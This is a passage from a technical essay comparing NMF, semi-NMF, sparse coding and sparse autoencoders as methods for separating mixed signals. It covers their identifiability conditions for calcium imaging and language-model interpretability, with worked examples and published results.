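Both accounts are nonnegative and fit exactly. The same is true of every account in between, which adds some fraction of the first footprint to the second. Because the second cell is never active without the first, NMF cannot determine whether the light in the top pixel comes from the first cell alone or partly from the second.

### When the data determine the edges

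David Donoho and Victoria Stodden coined the term separability for the condition that each source is active alone at some moment. The point recorded at that moment lies exactly on an edge of the cone. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) notes that remote sensing had used the idea earlier as the "pure-pixel assumption". Under this assumption, for each material on the ground, some pixel of the satellite image shows only that material.

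The computation is easy when the activities are separable. If the analyst rescales every moment so that its channels add up to one, the longest vector must be a source direction. The analyst removes that direction from all the data, takes the longest remaining vector, and repeats until there are K directions. An error in an early pick affects all later ones.

Separable activities are not enough for a unique answer, because the edges might still move outwards. Fu and colleagues point out that plain NMF can have a unique solution only if both the directions and the activities contain zeros. In the solo recording, each cell is missing from one pixel, so its direction contains a zero. A constant background breaks the condition, because it lights every pixel in every frame.

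*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes separability of both factors as a strong requirement that most data sets do not meet. A weaker one, called the sufficiently scattered condition, also guarantees uniqueness if both factors satisfy it. For three sources, it has a simple picture. Rescale the activities at each moment so that they add up to one, and plot them in a triangle whose corners stand for moments with a single active source. Separability requires a point at every corner. The scattered condition requires only that the area spanned by the points contains the circle inscribed in the triangle. For K sources, the circle becomes the cone of all x with

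x₁ + … + x_K ≥ √(K − 1) ‖x‖

A second, technical part of the condition excludes borderline cases. According to *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), this part typically holds when the first does.

Three neurons can satisfy the condition even if they fire only in pairs. If the two active neurons are always equally strong, the points sit at the midpoints of the triangle's sides and span an area too small to contain the circle. But if every pair fires both with one neuron more than twice as strong as the other and with the strengths reversed, the six resulting points span an area that contains the circle. With only two sources, the condition is the same as separability, which is why the second two-cell recording fails it.

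Fu and colleagues report that in simulations with random activities, the condition very probably holds once each source is silent for at least K − 1 moments. For 300 neurons, that means 299 silent frames each, which is few for a movie of several thousand. But the simulated silences fell at random, while neurons that fire together are also silent together. Checking the condition also requires the true sources, which the analyst does not have, and it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

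Fu and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't require zeros in the directions. It chooses the solution whose cone has the smallest volume. This recovers the sources if their activities are sufficiently scattered and their directions are linearly independent, even if some directions contain negative numbers. In the second two-cell recording, though, the smallest cone is the merged one, so the method gives a definite but wrong answer.

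### Why the assumption holds for fluorescence

A cell cannot emit negative light, so nonnegativity holds however the cells behave, unlike independence. Subtracting each pixel's average brightness during preprocessing, as ICA requires, destroys nonnegativity by making about half the movie's values negative.

Spikes cannot be negative either, which helps more than it may seem to. *A structured matrix factorization framework for large scale calcium imaging data analysis* requires the spike input

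s(t) = c(t) − γc(t − 1)

to be nonnegative, where c is a neuron's calcium level and γ is the fraction that remains after one frame. If γ is 0.9, a level of 10 cannot fall below 9 in the next frame. Suppose that two cells share the same γ and a merged account subtracts the second cell's calcium from the first cell's. It then also subtracts the second cell's spikes from the first cell's, so the constraint rules it out as soon as the second cell fires without the first. Calcium from separate spikes can overlap for many frames, but spike trains consist mostly of zeros, so cells are alone much more often in their spikes than in their calcium. The framework also favours small footprints and few spikes, so it does not rely on nonnegativity alone.

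### Where it holds in a network

Many networks pass their activations through a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, so every channel is nonnegative immediately afterwards. This made vision networks a natural place to try NMF. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) lists several such studies from 2022 and 2023, including CRAFT, which factorized a network's activations to find visual concepts.

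Dictionaries for vision models now usually come from SAEs, but a related idea is still in use. In 2025 Thomas Fel and colleagues restricted SAE directions to the convex hull of the data, so each direction has to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, whereas under separability it would be a single recorded vector. They found that this restriction made the directions more stable between training runs, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026).

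Feature directions can have negative entries even when a ReLU makes every channel nonnegative. If one feature raises a neuron by 5 and another lowers it by 2, the recorded value is 3. Plain NMF cannot represent the feature that lowers it.

The channels in recent language models are rarely even nonnegative. The MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers, are the most likely place to find nonnegative channels. But GPT-2 uses a smoothed version of ReLU that can be slightly negative, and Llama and Gemma multiply each activation by a second number that can be positive or negative. The coordinates of the residual stream can also have either sign, so plain NMF does not suit them.

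### Semi-NMF and the sparse autoencoder

In 2010, Chris Ding, Tao Li and Michael Jordan published semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (semi-NMF), a variant for signed data that requires the activities to be nonnegative but lets the directions have entries of either sign. The recorded points still lie in a cone, but the cone can now extend into the negative region, so nothing stops its edges from moving outwards.

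As a result, even the solo recording no longer has a unique answer. We can replace the second footprint, (0, 1, 3), with the second minus the first, (−2, 0, 3). If we also replace the first cell's activities with the sum of both cells' activities, (4, 2, 4), the fit is still exact. The same substitution works on any recording with two or more sources, so semi-NMF always needs a further rule. The smallest-volume rule could be used, but it requires linearly independent directions, which are impossible if there are more features than channels.

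| Method | Directions | Activities | Further restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | Either sign | Either sign | Independent activities |
| NMF | Nonnegative | Nonnegative | None |
| Semi-NMF | Either sign | Nonnegative | None, unless the analyst adds one |
| ReLU SAE | Either sign | Nonnegative | Sparse activities, computed by an encoder |

An SAE with a ReLU has the same sign pattern as semi-NMF. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, make the connection exact by starting from the problem of finding sparse, nonnegative activities z for a known dictionary D:

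minimize ½‖h − Dz − b₂‖² + λR(z), with z ≥ 0

Here R is a sparsity penalty and λ is its weight. A standard method for such problems starts at z = 0, takes one step that reduces the error, and then adjusts each entry for the penalty. With an L1 penalty, the adjustment subtracts λ and sets negative results to zero, which is a ReLU with a bias. If the penalty is instead a fixed λ per active latent, keeping an entry u lowers the total only when it reduces the error, by u²/2, by more than λ. This gives JumpReLU with a threshold of √(2λ). Allowing at most k active latents gives TopK. An SAE encoder is therefore a single step of this method, with learned weights instead of weights computed from D.

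Semi-NMF has no encoder and stores a separate activity for every component at every token, which limits how much text it can use. *DUNE* (2026) used semi-NMF as a baseline and had to restrict it to 400,000 tokens to fit the activities in GPU memory, whereas the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on billions of tokens.

### Semi-NMF on language models

Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. Each neuron in an MLP layer has a fixed vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. A semi-NMF direction is a weighted group of neurons, and multiplying it by the layer's output weights gives the vector that the group adds to the residual stream.

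The further rule they added was sparsity in the directions instead of the activities. At every training step, a "winner-take-all" operation kept the largest 1% of each direction's entries (5% for GPT-2) and set the others to zero. In Llama, with 14,336 neurons per layer, each direction could use about 143. They alternated between a least-squares solution for the directions and a multiplicative update for the activities:

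C ← C ⊙ √( ([AᵀY]⁺ + [AᵀA]⁻C) / ([AᵀY]⁻ + [AᵀA]⁺C) )

The superscripts ⁺ and ⁻ denote the magnitudes of the positive and negative entries, so the numerator and denominator stay nonnegative even if A and Y have negative entries.

Shafran and colleagues used a very small data set of 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts, all written by a language model. They fitted between 100 and 400 components per layer to these sentences.

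#### Detecting concepts

To test whether a component responds to a recognisable concept, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe the tokens where it was most active, then write five new sentences that matched the description and five that didn't. The score was the logarithm of the ratio between the component's average similarity to the matching sentences and to the others, so a positive score means that it responded more to the matching ones. In most layers, over three quarters of the components scored above zero. The components did about as well as or better than latents from large public SAEs, and better than SAEs with 100 latents trained on the same sentences as the components.

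The small SAEs are a weak baseline. SAEs normally have many more latents and are trained on far more text. Shafran and colleagues also report that the small ones were hard to train, with latents that were either active too often or never active. They trained 252 of these SAEs in search of good settings.

#### Steering

A second test measured whether adding a component's direction to the activations makes the model write about the concept. Shafran and colleagues had the model continue the words "I think that" while they added the direction at seven strengths and with both signs. GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and on fluency. The test covered only Llama and Gemma, with 100 components per layer.

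Semi-NMF beat the public SAEs and the small ones in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, even though that method uses labelled examples and semi-NMF does not. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. All the methods had only modest success. Semi-NMF's average combined score in Llama ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in a later one, out of a possible 2. The comparison with public SAEs may favour semi-NMF, because its components came from text about 20 clear concepts, while the SAE latents were a random sample from much larger dictionaries.

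Three kinds of starting values for the algorithm gave similar average scores in both tests. Similar scores do not show that the starting values led to the same components, which is what matters for identifiability, and Shafran and colleagues did not compare the components.

#### Factorizing the factors

They also repeatedly applied semi-NMF to the directions it had found, using fewer components each time. On sentences about units of time, components for single weekdays in GPT-2 Small merged into broader ones for the middle or end of the week, and then into one for days in general. Any method must merge something when it has fewer components, so the hierarchy alone is weak evidence about the network.

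Interventions provide better evidence. In GPT-2 Large, the weekday components shared a core group of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven weekday names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. In a broader test on Llama, a parent component promoted 46% of the words that its children promoted most, compared with 5% for randomly chosen components. Shafran and colleagues conclude that when a larger SAE splits one latent into several, the split may reflect how the network builds specific concepts out of shared neurons.

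They used at most 500 components and left open whether the method works with thousands. A small number of components can be enough when the aim is narrow. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses semi-NMF to erase knowledge of a chosen concept from a model. The method factorizes the activations on text about the concept and on neutral text, picks out the components specific to the concept, and edits the MLP weights to remove them.

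### Do features have only one sign?

A nonnegative activity suits a feature that is either absent or present to some degree, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Other concepts seem to have two opposite ends. Suppose a network represents sentiment along a direction d, with an activity of +3 for an enthusiastic review and −3 for a scathing one. An SAE with nonnegative activities cannot express −3, so it needs two dictionary entries, a latent with direction d and another with direction −d. The SAE does not record that both describe the same axis.

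Zhu and colleagues remove the nonnegativity constraint with AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the encoder produces 2.0, −3.5, 0.4 and 1.1 and k is 2, TopK keeps 2.0 and 1.1, while AbsTopK keeps −3.5 and 2.0. In a demonstration with pairs of sentences that differed in one word, a single AbsTopK latent was positive at "man" and negative at "woman".

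They found that AbsTopK usually reconstructed the activations of four language models more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU. In their full results on six benchmark tasks, each run on eight combinations of model and layer, AbsTopK scored highest in 40 of the 48 cases. Its lead was most consistent on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting latents can stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue.

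An independent test gave a less favourable picture. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello trained both designs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per token:

| Measure | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| Similarity of directions between training runs | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| Overlap of active latents between training runs | 0.398 | 0.631 |
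| Spurious correlation removal | 0.381 | 0.330 |

AbsTopK was more stable from run to run but worse at reconstruction, and it lost on the task where it had previously done best. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello suggest that differences in training may explain the conflicting reconstruction results. The benchmark may also favour TopK, because the benchmark deletes a latent by setting its activity to zero. Zero means the concept is absent for a one-sided latent, but it is the middle of the axis for a signed one.

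They also tested both designs on artificial data in which every source was equally likely to be positive or negative. AbsTopK did much better there, with an error of 0.318 against 0.447. If nearly all the features in Pythia were signed like this, AbsTopK should have had an advantage there too. It didn't, which suggests that many features are one-sided, though the encoder or the training procedure could also be responsible. A mixture of both kinds would need a more flexible design. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) moves toward this by replacing the fixed number k with learned thresholds for positive and negative values.

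Two opposite directions can represent unrelated concepts. In the first section's superposition example, a network stored two unrelated features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. An AbsTopK SAE could describe this number with one signed latent, and a TopK SAE with two one-sided latents. Both descriptions would fit equally well, even if f₁ stood for baking and f₂ for tax law. To choose between them, a researcher would have to look beyond the activations, for instance at whether the two directions have opposite effects on later layers or unrelated ones.

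## Separating more sources than channels by assuming sparsity

Semi-NMF showed that nonnegative activities alone do not determine a unique answer. In the earlier examples, different solutions explained the same recording with different directions. When a dictionary has more directions than channels, the activities are also ambiguous, even if the directions are exactly right.

Suppose that two channels record three sources, whose directions all have length one:

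v₁ = (1, 0)  v₂ = (0, 1)  v₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

The combination 3v₁ + 4v₂ − 5v₃ is zero, so adding any multiple of it leaves the recording unchanged. These are three of the infinitely many accounts of the recording (3, 5):

| Activity of v₁ | Activity of v₂ | Activity of v₃ | Active sources | Sum of activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

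In general, K directions in d channels leave at least K − d numbers free at every moment. An SAE with 4,096 latents for the 768 channels of Pythia-160M has 3,328 free numbers for each token.

Sparsity removes most of this freedom. If at most two sources can be active and activities cannot be negative, only the accounts (3, 5, 0) and (0, 1, 5) remain. Both have two active sources, so counting active sources does not distinguish them. Minimizing an L1 penalty would give (0, 1, 5) because its activities have the smaller sum, even if the true activities were (3, 5, 0). If only one source can be active at a time, there is no ambiguity, and the recording (6, 8) can only be 10v₃.

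### When a sparse account is unique

Suppose two different combinations of k active sources produce the same recording. Subtracting one from the other gives at most 2k directions that, with nonzero weights, sum to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, so at most one combination of k sources can then produce the recording. With two channels, any three directions are linearly dependent, so this argument guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1.

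Checking every set of 2k directions is impossible for a large dictionary. A simpler test uses the coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two directions of length one:

μ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for i ≠ j

In the example, v₂ and v₃ have an overlap of 0.8. Within a set of 2k directions, the overlaps of one direction with all the others add up to at most (2k − 1)μ. If this total is below 1, the set must be linearly independent, so an account is unique whenever

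k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

Coherence cannot be arbitrarily low when directions outnumber channels. As Shi and colleagues explain, the Welch bound requires

μ ≥ √((K − d) / (d(K − 1)))

A dictionary of 4,096 directions in 768 channels has a coherence of at least 0.033, so this test guarantees uniqueness for at most 15 active latents, less than half the number that TopK SAEs commonly use.

The restricted isometry property gives a stronger guarantee. A dictionary D has this property for a given number of active sources if every z with that many nonzero entries satisfies

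(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1. In other words, multiplying by D roughly preserves the length of a sparse vector. If this holds for 2k active sources, the difference between two accounts with k active sources cannot disappear in the recording. In the example it does disappear: the difference (3, 4, −5) has a squared length of 50, but D maps it to zero.

Finding the sparsest account directly is NP-hard, but if δ is small enough, minimizing the sum of the absolute activities finds the same account and is much easier. Random directions very probably have the property if d is at least a constant times k log(K/k). This expression is about 185 for 40 active latents out of 4,096, and only about 541 for 40 out of 30 million. These figures leave out the constant, so 768 channels may not be enough, but the number required grows slowly with the size of the dictionary. This is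 the main mathematical reason to hope that a network's features are recoverable even if they greatly outnumber its channels.

A trained network's directions are not random, however. Engineers who use these results can choose how to measure a signal, but an interpretability researcher has to work with the directions that training produced. Shi and colleagues note that features which often occur together may end up with similar directions, because each then helps reconstruct the other. The property could therefore fail for the most common combinations of features.

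Spreading the directions out evenly does not solve the problem either. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have the lowest possible coherence, 0.5, but they add up to zero, so the channels show the same thing when all three sources are equally active as when none is.

### From photographs to language models

Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced sparse coding in 1996 to explain how the visual cortex might represent natural scenes. Given a collection of recordings h, they looked for a dictionary D and activities z that minimize

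‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

added up over all the recordings. The penalty weight λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. An algorithm usually alternates between finding sparse activities for the current dictionary and improving the dictionary for the current activities. When Olshausen and Field applied the method to patches of photographs, it learned small, oriented stripes and edges, similar to the patterns that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to.

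Researchers later applied sparse coding to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Klindt and colleagues trace this history. Several studies used a word intrusion test, in which people see a few words that score highly on one coordinate and one that does not, and try to pick out the odd one. In 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues reported that precision rose from 46% with an ordinary compressed embedding to 92% with a sparse, nonnegative one. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues found a smaller gain in 2015, from 57% to 71%. By 2021, researchers were applying sparse coding to every layer of the language model BERT.

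SAEs kept the sparse coding objective but replaced the separate optimization for every recording with a one-step encoder, whose estimates can be less accurate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE as sparse coding with the extra constraint that its encoder must be able to compute the activities. Different encoders therefore tend to separate the same data into different sources.

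### The prior in the penalty

Olshausen and Field also gave their objective a statistical reading, which Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, apply to SAEs. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian, and that before seeing the data we have a prior, a probability distribution over the possible activities. By Bayes' rule, the most probable activities for a recording h minimize

‖h − Dz‖² / (2σ²) − log p(z)

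where σ² is the variance of the noise. This matches the sparse coding objective, up to scale, if −log p(z) is proportional to the sum of the absolute activities. The prior is then a product:

p(z) ∝ e^(−ν|z₁|) · e^(−ν|z₂|) · … · e^(−ν|z_K|)

where ν sets how quickly the probability falls as an activity grows. Each factor is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. (If activities cannot be negative, only its right half applies.) A product of separate factors means that the latents are independent. All the factors are also the same, so the prior expects every latent to be equally active on average.

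Features of language probably break both assumptions, and the dog and animal example from the ICA section shows how this can change the answer. The animal feature is present at 10% of tokens and the dog feature at 2%, always together with the animal feature. Suppose that each has an activity of 1 when present and that their directions are at right angles. If each latent represents one of these features, the average L1 penalty is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 per token. Now let one latent represent animals other than dogs, and give the other the sum of the two directions, rescaled to length one. The first has an activity of 1 at 8% of tokens and the second an activity of √2 at 2%, so the average penalty falls to 0.108. Both solutions fit the data perfectly, so the L1 penalty favours the merged one. A prior that included the dependence between dogs and animals would not add an extra penalty for the combination.

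An SAE assumes independence less strictly than ICA does. ICA forces its components to be uncorrelated, whereas an SAE can return correlated latents if they reduce the reconstruction error enough. But among solutions that fit the data equally well, the sparsity penalty still favours independent latents.

#### The link to ICA

Sparse coding reduces to ICA for sources with heavy tails when there are as many directions as channels and no noise. After whitening, every rotation of the axes fits the data perfectly, so the penalty alone determines the best rotation, which minimizes the components' average absolute values.

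The average absolute value measures non-Gaussianity. Among variables with a variance of 1, it is 0.80 for a Gaussian and 0.71 for a Laplace variable, so minimizing it finds heavy-tailed directions. FastICA's log cosh y is almost the same measure.

Sparse coding and FastICA differ for flat distributions. At unit variance, a uniform source has an average absolute value of 0.87, and an equal mixture of two such sources has 0.82. Sparse coding favors the smaller value, so it would return the mixture. FastICA can find the separate sources because it uses any departure from a Gaussian. This difference matters little if features are absent most of the time, since their distributions then have heavy tails.

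#### What TopK assumes

According to Lubana and colleagues, the TopK rule corresponds to a prior in which exactly k latents are active and every set of k is equally likely. Under this prior, the sizes of the active latents are independent, and large values are as probable as small ones within some range.

This prior still assumes that the latents are nearly independent. With 40 active latents out of 4,096, each is active at 0.98% of tokens, and learning that one is active lowers the probability for any other only to 0.95%. Such a prior cannot represent a dog feature that always occurs with an animal feature, or one feature that is a hundred times more common than another.

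Fixing the number of active features at k for every input is a further assumption, since a dense technical phrase probably involves more features than a comma. JumpReLU lets the number vary, but its prior also makes all sets of the same number of features equally likely. Hindupur and colleagues point out that a fixed k suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions, but a network may represent one concept along a line and another, such as the days of the week, in a plane.

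The encoders also differ in the shape of the regions where their latents are active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that a ReLU latent's activity does not depend on the other latents, so it is active on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent can switch off just because k others have larger values, which can split its active region into several pieces.

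#### Independence between tokens

The penalty is also a sum over tokens, so it treats each token as unrelated to the ones before it. Shuffling the activations from a book would not change an SAE's loss. But Lubana and colleagues found that in language models, the activations at the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance of the current one, and that activations occupied more dimensions later in the text.

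Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, tested a prior that includes such dependence. Neighbouring image patches often show the same object, so their method adds a term that favours similar activities in neighbouring patches, along with a separate part for local detail. This improved the recovery of known directions in 288 of 300 artificial settings. The data in these settings contained the spatial structure that the method assumes, so the result mainly shows that a correct prior helps. On a real vision model, the latents covered whole objects more consistently, but the reconstruction was less accurate.

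Calcium imaging methods have used this kind of information for years by assuming that calcium decays at a steady rate between spikes. They can assume this because the chemistry of the indicator determines the decay. There is no comparable law for how a feature should persist from one token to the next.

### When an SAE recovers every feature

None of the guarantees for sparse coding automatically apply to SAEs, whose simple encoder may not find the account that the theory singles out. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore analysed a simplified SAE directly. It has no biases or L1 penalty, and its decoder uses the same weights as its encoder. They proved that it can recover every feature under four conditions:

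- The features' activities are independent and identically distributed.
- No two directions have a positive overlap.
- There are at least as many latents as features.
- The probability that any given feature is absent approaches 1.

Under the last condition, almost every token that has an active feature has only one. Cui and colleagues also proved that the solution is unique, apart from order, when the number of latents equals the number of features. Researchers cannot ensure that the two numbers match, because they do not know how many features there are.

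The condition on overlaps is strict because, in d dimensions, at most 2d directions can have no positive overlaps with one another. For 768 channels, the theorem covers at most 1,536 features, while SAEs for networks of this size often have tens of thousands of latents.

Without extreme sparsity, the SAE may learn the right directions and still get the activities wrong. Cui and colleagues give an example with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and activities of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The recording is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns activities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears inactive.

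No other method could do better here from the recording alone, because the SAE's answer also fits the recording perfectly and is sparser than the truth. The SAE does fall short in a second example, where three directions 120 degrees apart have activities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Since the directions add up to zero, activities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would give exactly the same recording, and a full optimization could find them. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, which does not reconstruct the recording.

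### A stable dictionary is not enough

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello set a weaker requirement than recovering the true features. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent training runs, with unlimited data from the same distribution, would give approximately the same results for both the dictionary and the activities, apart from order and sign. This definition does not assume that true features exist, so researchers can test it on real networks. It is a minimum requirement for recovering true features, because if two runs give different answers, at least one must be wrong.

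They first prove that matching dictionaries do not guarantee matching activities. For any k of at least 2, with enough channels and latents, there is a dictionary for which every sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative. The alternative also uses at most k latents, but it activates a different set of them for some inputs. The proof places four directions in one plane, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The recording (3, 3) is then 3 times each of the first two, or about 2.24 times each of the last two. The theorem shows that comparing directions alone could miss this problem, but it concerns a dictionary built for the purpose, so it does not show that real dictionaries have it.

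#### An isometry condition for observed combinations

The restricted isometry property would rule out such rivals, but checking it is infeasible because a dictionary of 4,096 latents has more than 10⁹⁶ possible sets of 40. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello therefore require the property only for combinations that occur in the data. They take the latents active for one input, add those active for another, and require D to roughly preserve the lengths of vectors that use only latents in this combined set.

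They prove that two SAEs which meet this condition must have nearly the same dictionaries and activities, and that the difference disappears as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The proof also assumes that each set of active latents varies in all its dimensions. While formalizing the proof in Lean with the help of GPT-6 Astra, they discovered that an earlier version of this assumption was too weak and replaced it.

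Another assumption, called sufficient richness, requires every latent to appear in two sets of active latents that have no other latent in common. For every pair of latents, there must also be two sets with no latents in common, each containing one of the pair.

A dog latent that is active only when an animal latent is active breaks this rule, because any two sets that contain the dog latent also share the animal latent. The merged description, with dogs and *animals other than dogs*, can satisfy the rule. Two training runs could therefore agree on the merged latents and both be wrong about the network's features. A latent that is active at every token breaks the rule for every other latent, because any two sets that share another latent also share this one. A strong shared background could produce such a latent.

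The theorem also requires a much smaller reconstruction error than SAEs achieve, so although it identifies conditions that help, its guarantee does not cover the SAEs researchers use now. For activations of length one and 40 active latents, the stated bound allows an error of at most about 1/150, even with a perfect isometry. The TopK SAE for Pythia-160M had an error of roughly 0.4 on this scale.

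#### How much the changes help

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello turned the theory into a design called iSAE. It starts from AbsTopK, which allows signed activities, and adds a penalty on overlaps between latents that might be active together. For a set S of latents, the penalty is

(1/|S|) Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different latents in S. To keep the cost down, they compute it for the 2k latents with the largest encoder outputs at each token. A second version also replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one.

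They measured stability by matching the latents of two runs and comparing which were active for the same input. The score is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either:

| Data | TopK | AbsTopK | iSAE | iSAE, five-step encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, random directions | 0.113 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.997 |
| Artificial, clustered directions | 0.149 | 0.393 | 0.497 | 0.873 |
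| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.526 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 0.519 | 0.524 | 0.585 | 0.356 |

The full design is almost perfectly stable on artificial data, but the results on real activations are mixed. For Pythia, the overlap penalty made the SAE less stable than AbsTopK, although it was still more stable than TopK. The five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error for both real networks (0.148 for Pythia), but its activities were the least stable across runs.

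The penalty did reduce the overlaps. Its value for Pythia fell from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.103 expected from 80 random directions in 768 channels. But the penalty is an average, while the theorem depends on the worst deviation in each set, so a low value does not show that the isometry condition holds. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello suspect that the training algorithm is now the main obstacle. The artificial data also matched the model exactly, with no noise and with activities that were independent before the sparsity rule was applied, whereas real activations may not fit the model as well.

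#### Separating differences instead

One approach is to avoid having more sources than channels. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) subtract the activations for one text from those for another, which cancels out whatever the texts share. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in only three of their five concepts. An autoencoder then learns a sparse representation of the difference.

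Joshi and colleagues prove that this recovers the changing concepts, apart from order and scale, if the network represents concepts linearly and the combinations that change are varied enough. The concepts may be correlated, but the number that change anywhere in the data set must not exceed the number of channels, and their directions must be linearly independent. This is realistic for a collection of texts that vary in a few hundred known ways, but less so for general text, where almost any concept can change from one passage to another.

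### Does compressed sensing apply to neural networks?

In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) make the most optimistic case for recovering features. They argue mathematically that a network trained for classification represents the hidden variables behind its data linearly, and that if those variables are sparse, compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) guarantees that they can be recovered. People can then judge whether the recovered variables are interpretable.

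The first step relies on a theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues. Suppose hidden variables generate the data through a nonlinear process, and a network followed by a linear classifier reaches the lowest possible classification loss. Then, under certain assumptions about the process, the network's representation is a linear function of the hidden variables. If this held for language models, it would justify the mixing equation that the rest of the analysis assumes.

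But the theorem assumes that the representation has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2025 preprint, and add that superposition matters because the two numbers usually differ. The theorem and compressed sensing therefore apply to different cases. When the numbers are equal, the linear mixture is invertible, so a larger dictionary is unnecessary, and ICA could separate the sources if they were independent and non-Gaussian. When there are more features than channels, compressed sensing would be useful, but the theorem no longer guarantees a linear mixture. The theorem also places the variables on a sphere, where typically all of them are active, while compressed sensing needs most of them to be zero.

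A linear mixture may still be a good approximation, as the sums of image representations in the first section suggested, but it cannot be a complete description. The preprint gives the example of "a blue triangle and a red square". If a network only added one direction for each word, it would represent "a red triangle and a blue square" identically. To tell them apart, it needs features for combinations, such as "blue triangle", or some other way to track which colour belongs to which shape.

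The basic theory of compressed sensing also assumes that the directions are known, whereas an SAE has to learn them. Other theorems show that sufficiently varied sparse data can determine the directions too, and the preprint suggests that SAEs disagree between runs because they are poor algorithms for a solvable problem. The artificial tests of iSAE support this explanation, since better algorithms nearly eliminated the disagreement there. The tests on Pythia have not supported it so far.

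### Assumptions in common

ICA, NMF and SAEs share the mixing equation, and their basic versions all ignore the order of the samples. The main assumption SAEs add is that few sources are active at once, which makes it possible to look for more sources than channels.

| Assumption | ICA | NMF | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording is a sum of fixed directions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of moments does not matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
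| Independent activities | Yes | No | Favoured by L1, nearly so under TopK |
| Nonnegative activities | No | Yes | Yes, except AbsTopK and similar designs |
| Nonnegative directions | No | Yes | No |
| Shape of the activities | At most one Gaussian source | Enough zeros for a unique answer | Few active at once |
| More sources than channels | No | Not in the usual uniqueness results | Yes |
| Best available guarantee | Recovers the sources | Recovers the sources if they are sufficiently scattered | Recovers them under extreme sparsity, or gives stable answers under an isometry condition |

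## Removing a strong background from calcium recordings

NMF and sparse coding both rely on each source being absent from some channels or at some moments. The background of a calcium movie is present in every pixel and every frame, and in recordings from a miniature microscope it usually varies more than the neurons' signals do. The model Y = AC + B + E therefore gives the background a separate term, B. It is difficult to restrict B enough that it cannot absorb the neurons' signals while keeping it flexible enough that none of the background ends up in AC, the term for the neurons.

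### Where the background comes from

A miniature microscope lights up the tissue above and below its focal plane and collects fluorescence from all of it. In *Benchmarking miniaturized microscopy against two-photon calcium imaging using single-cell orientation tuning*, Glas, Hübener and colleagues (2019) measured the resulting blur with fluorescent beads 0.2 micrometres across. A bead's image was about 33 micrometres deep under the miniature microscope but only 2.8 micrometres deep under a two-photon microscope, which excites fluorescence almost exclusively where its laser is focused.

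Cells outside the focal plane appear as wide, overlapping blurs. The neuropil adds a diffuse glow, and blood vessels change the brightness around them as blood flows through. The indicator also slowly bleaches and the focal plane drifts up or down, both of which affect most of the image at once. In a recording from a mouse's striatum, a structure deep in the brain, *Efficient and accurate extraction of in vivo calcium signals* attributed about 90% of an average pixel's variance to the background and less than 10% to neurons. The imbalance is smaller inside a bright cell. In one example from the paper, the neuron's signal had about a quarter of the variance of the raw trace.

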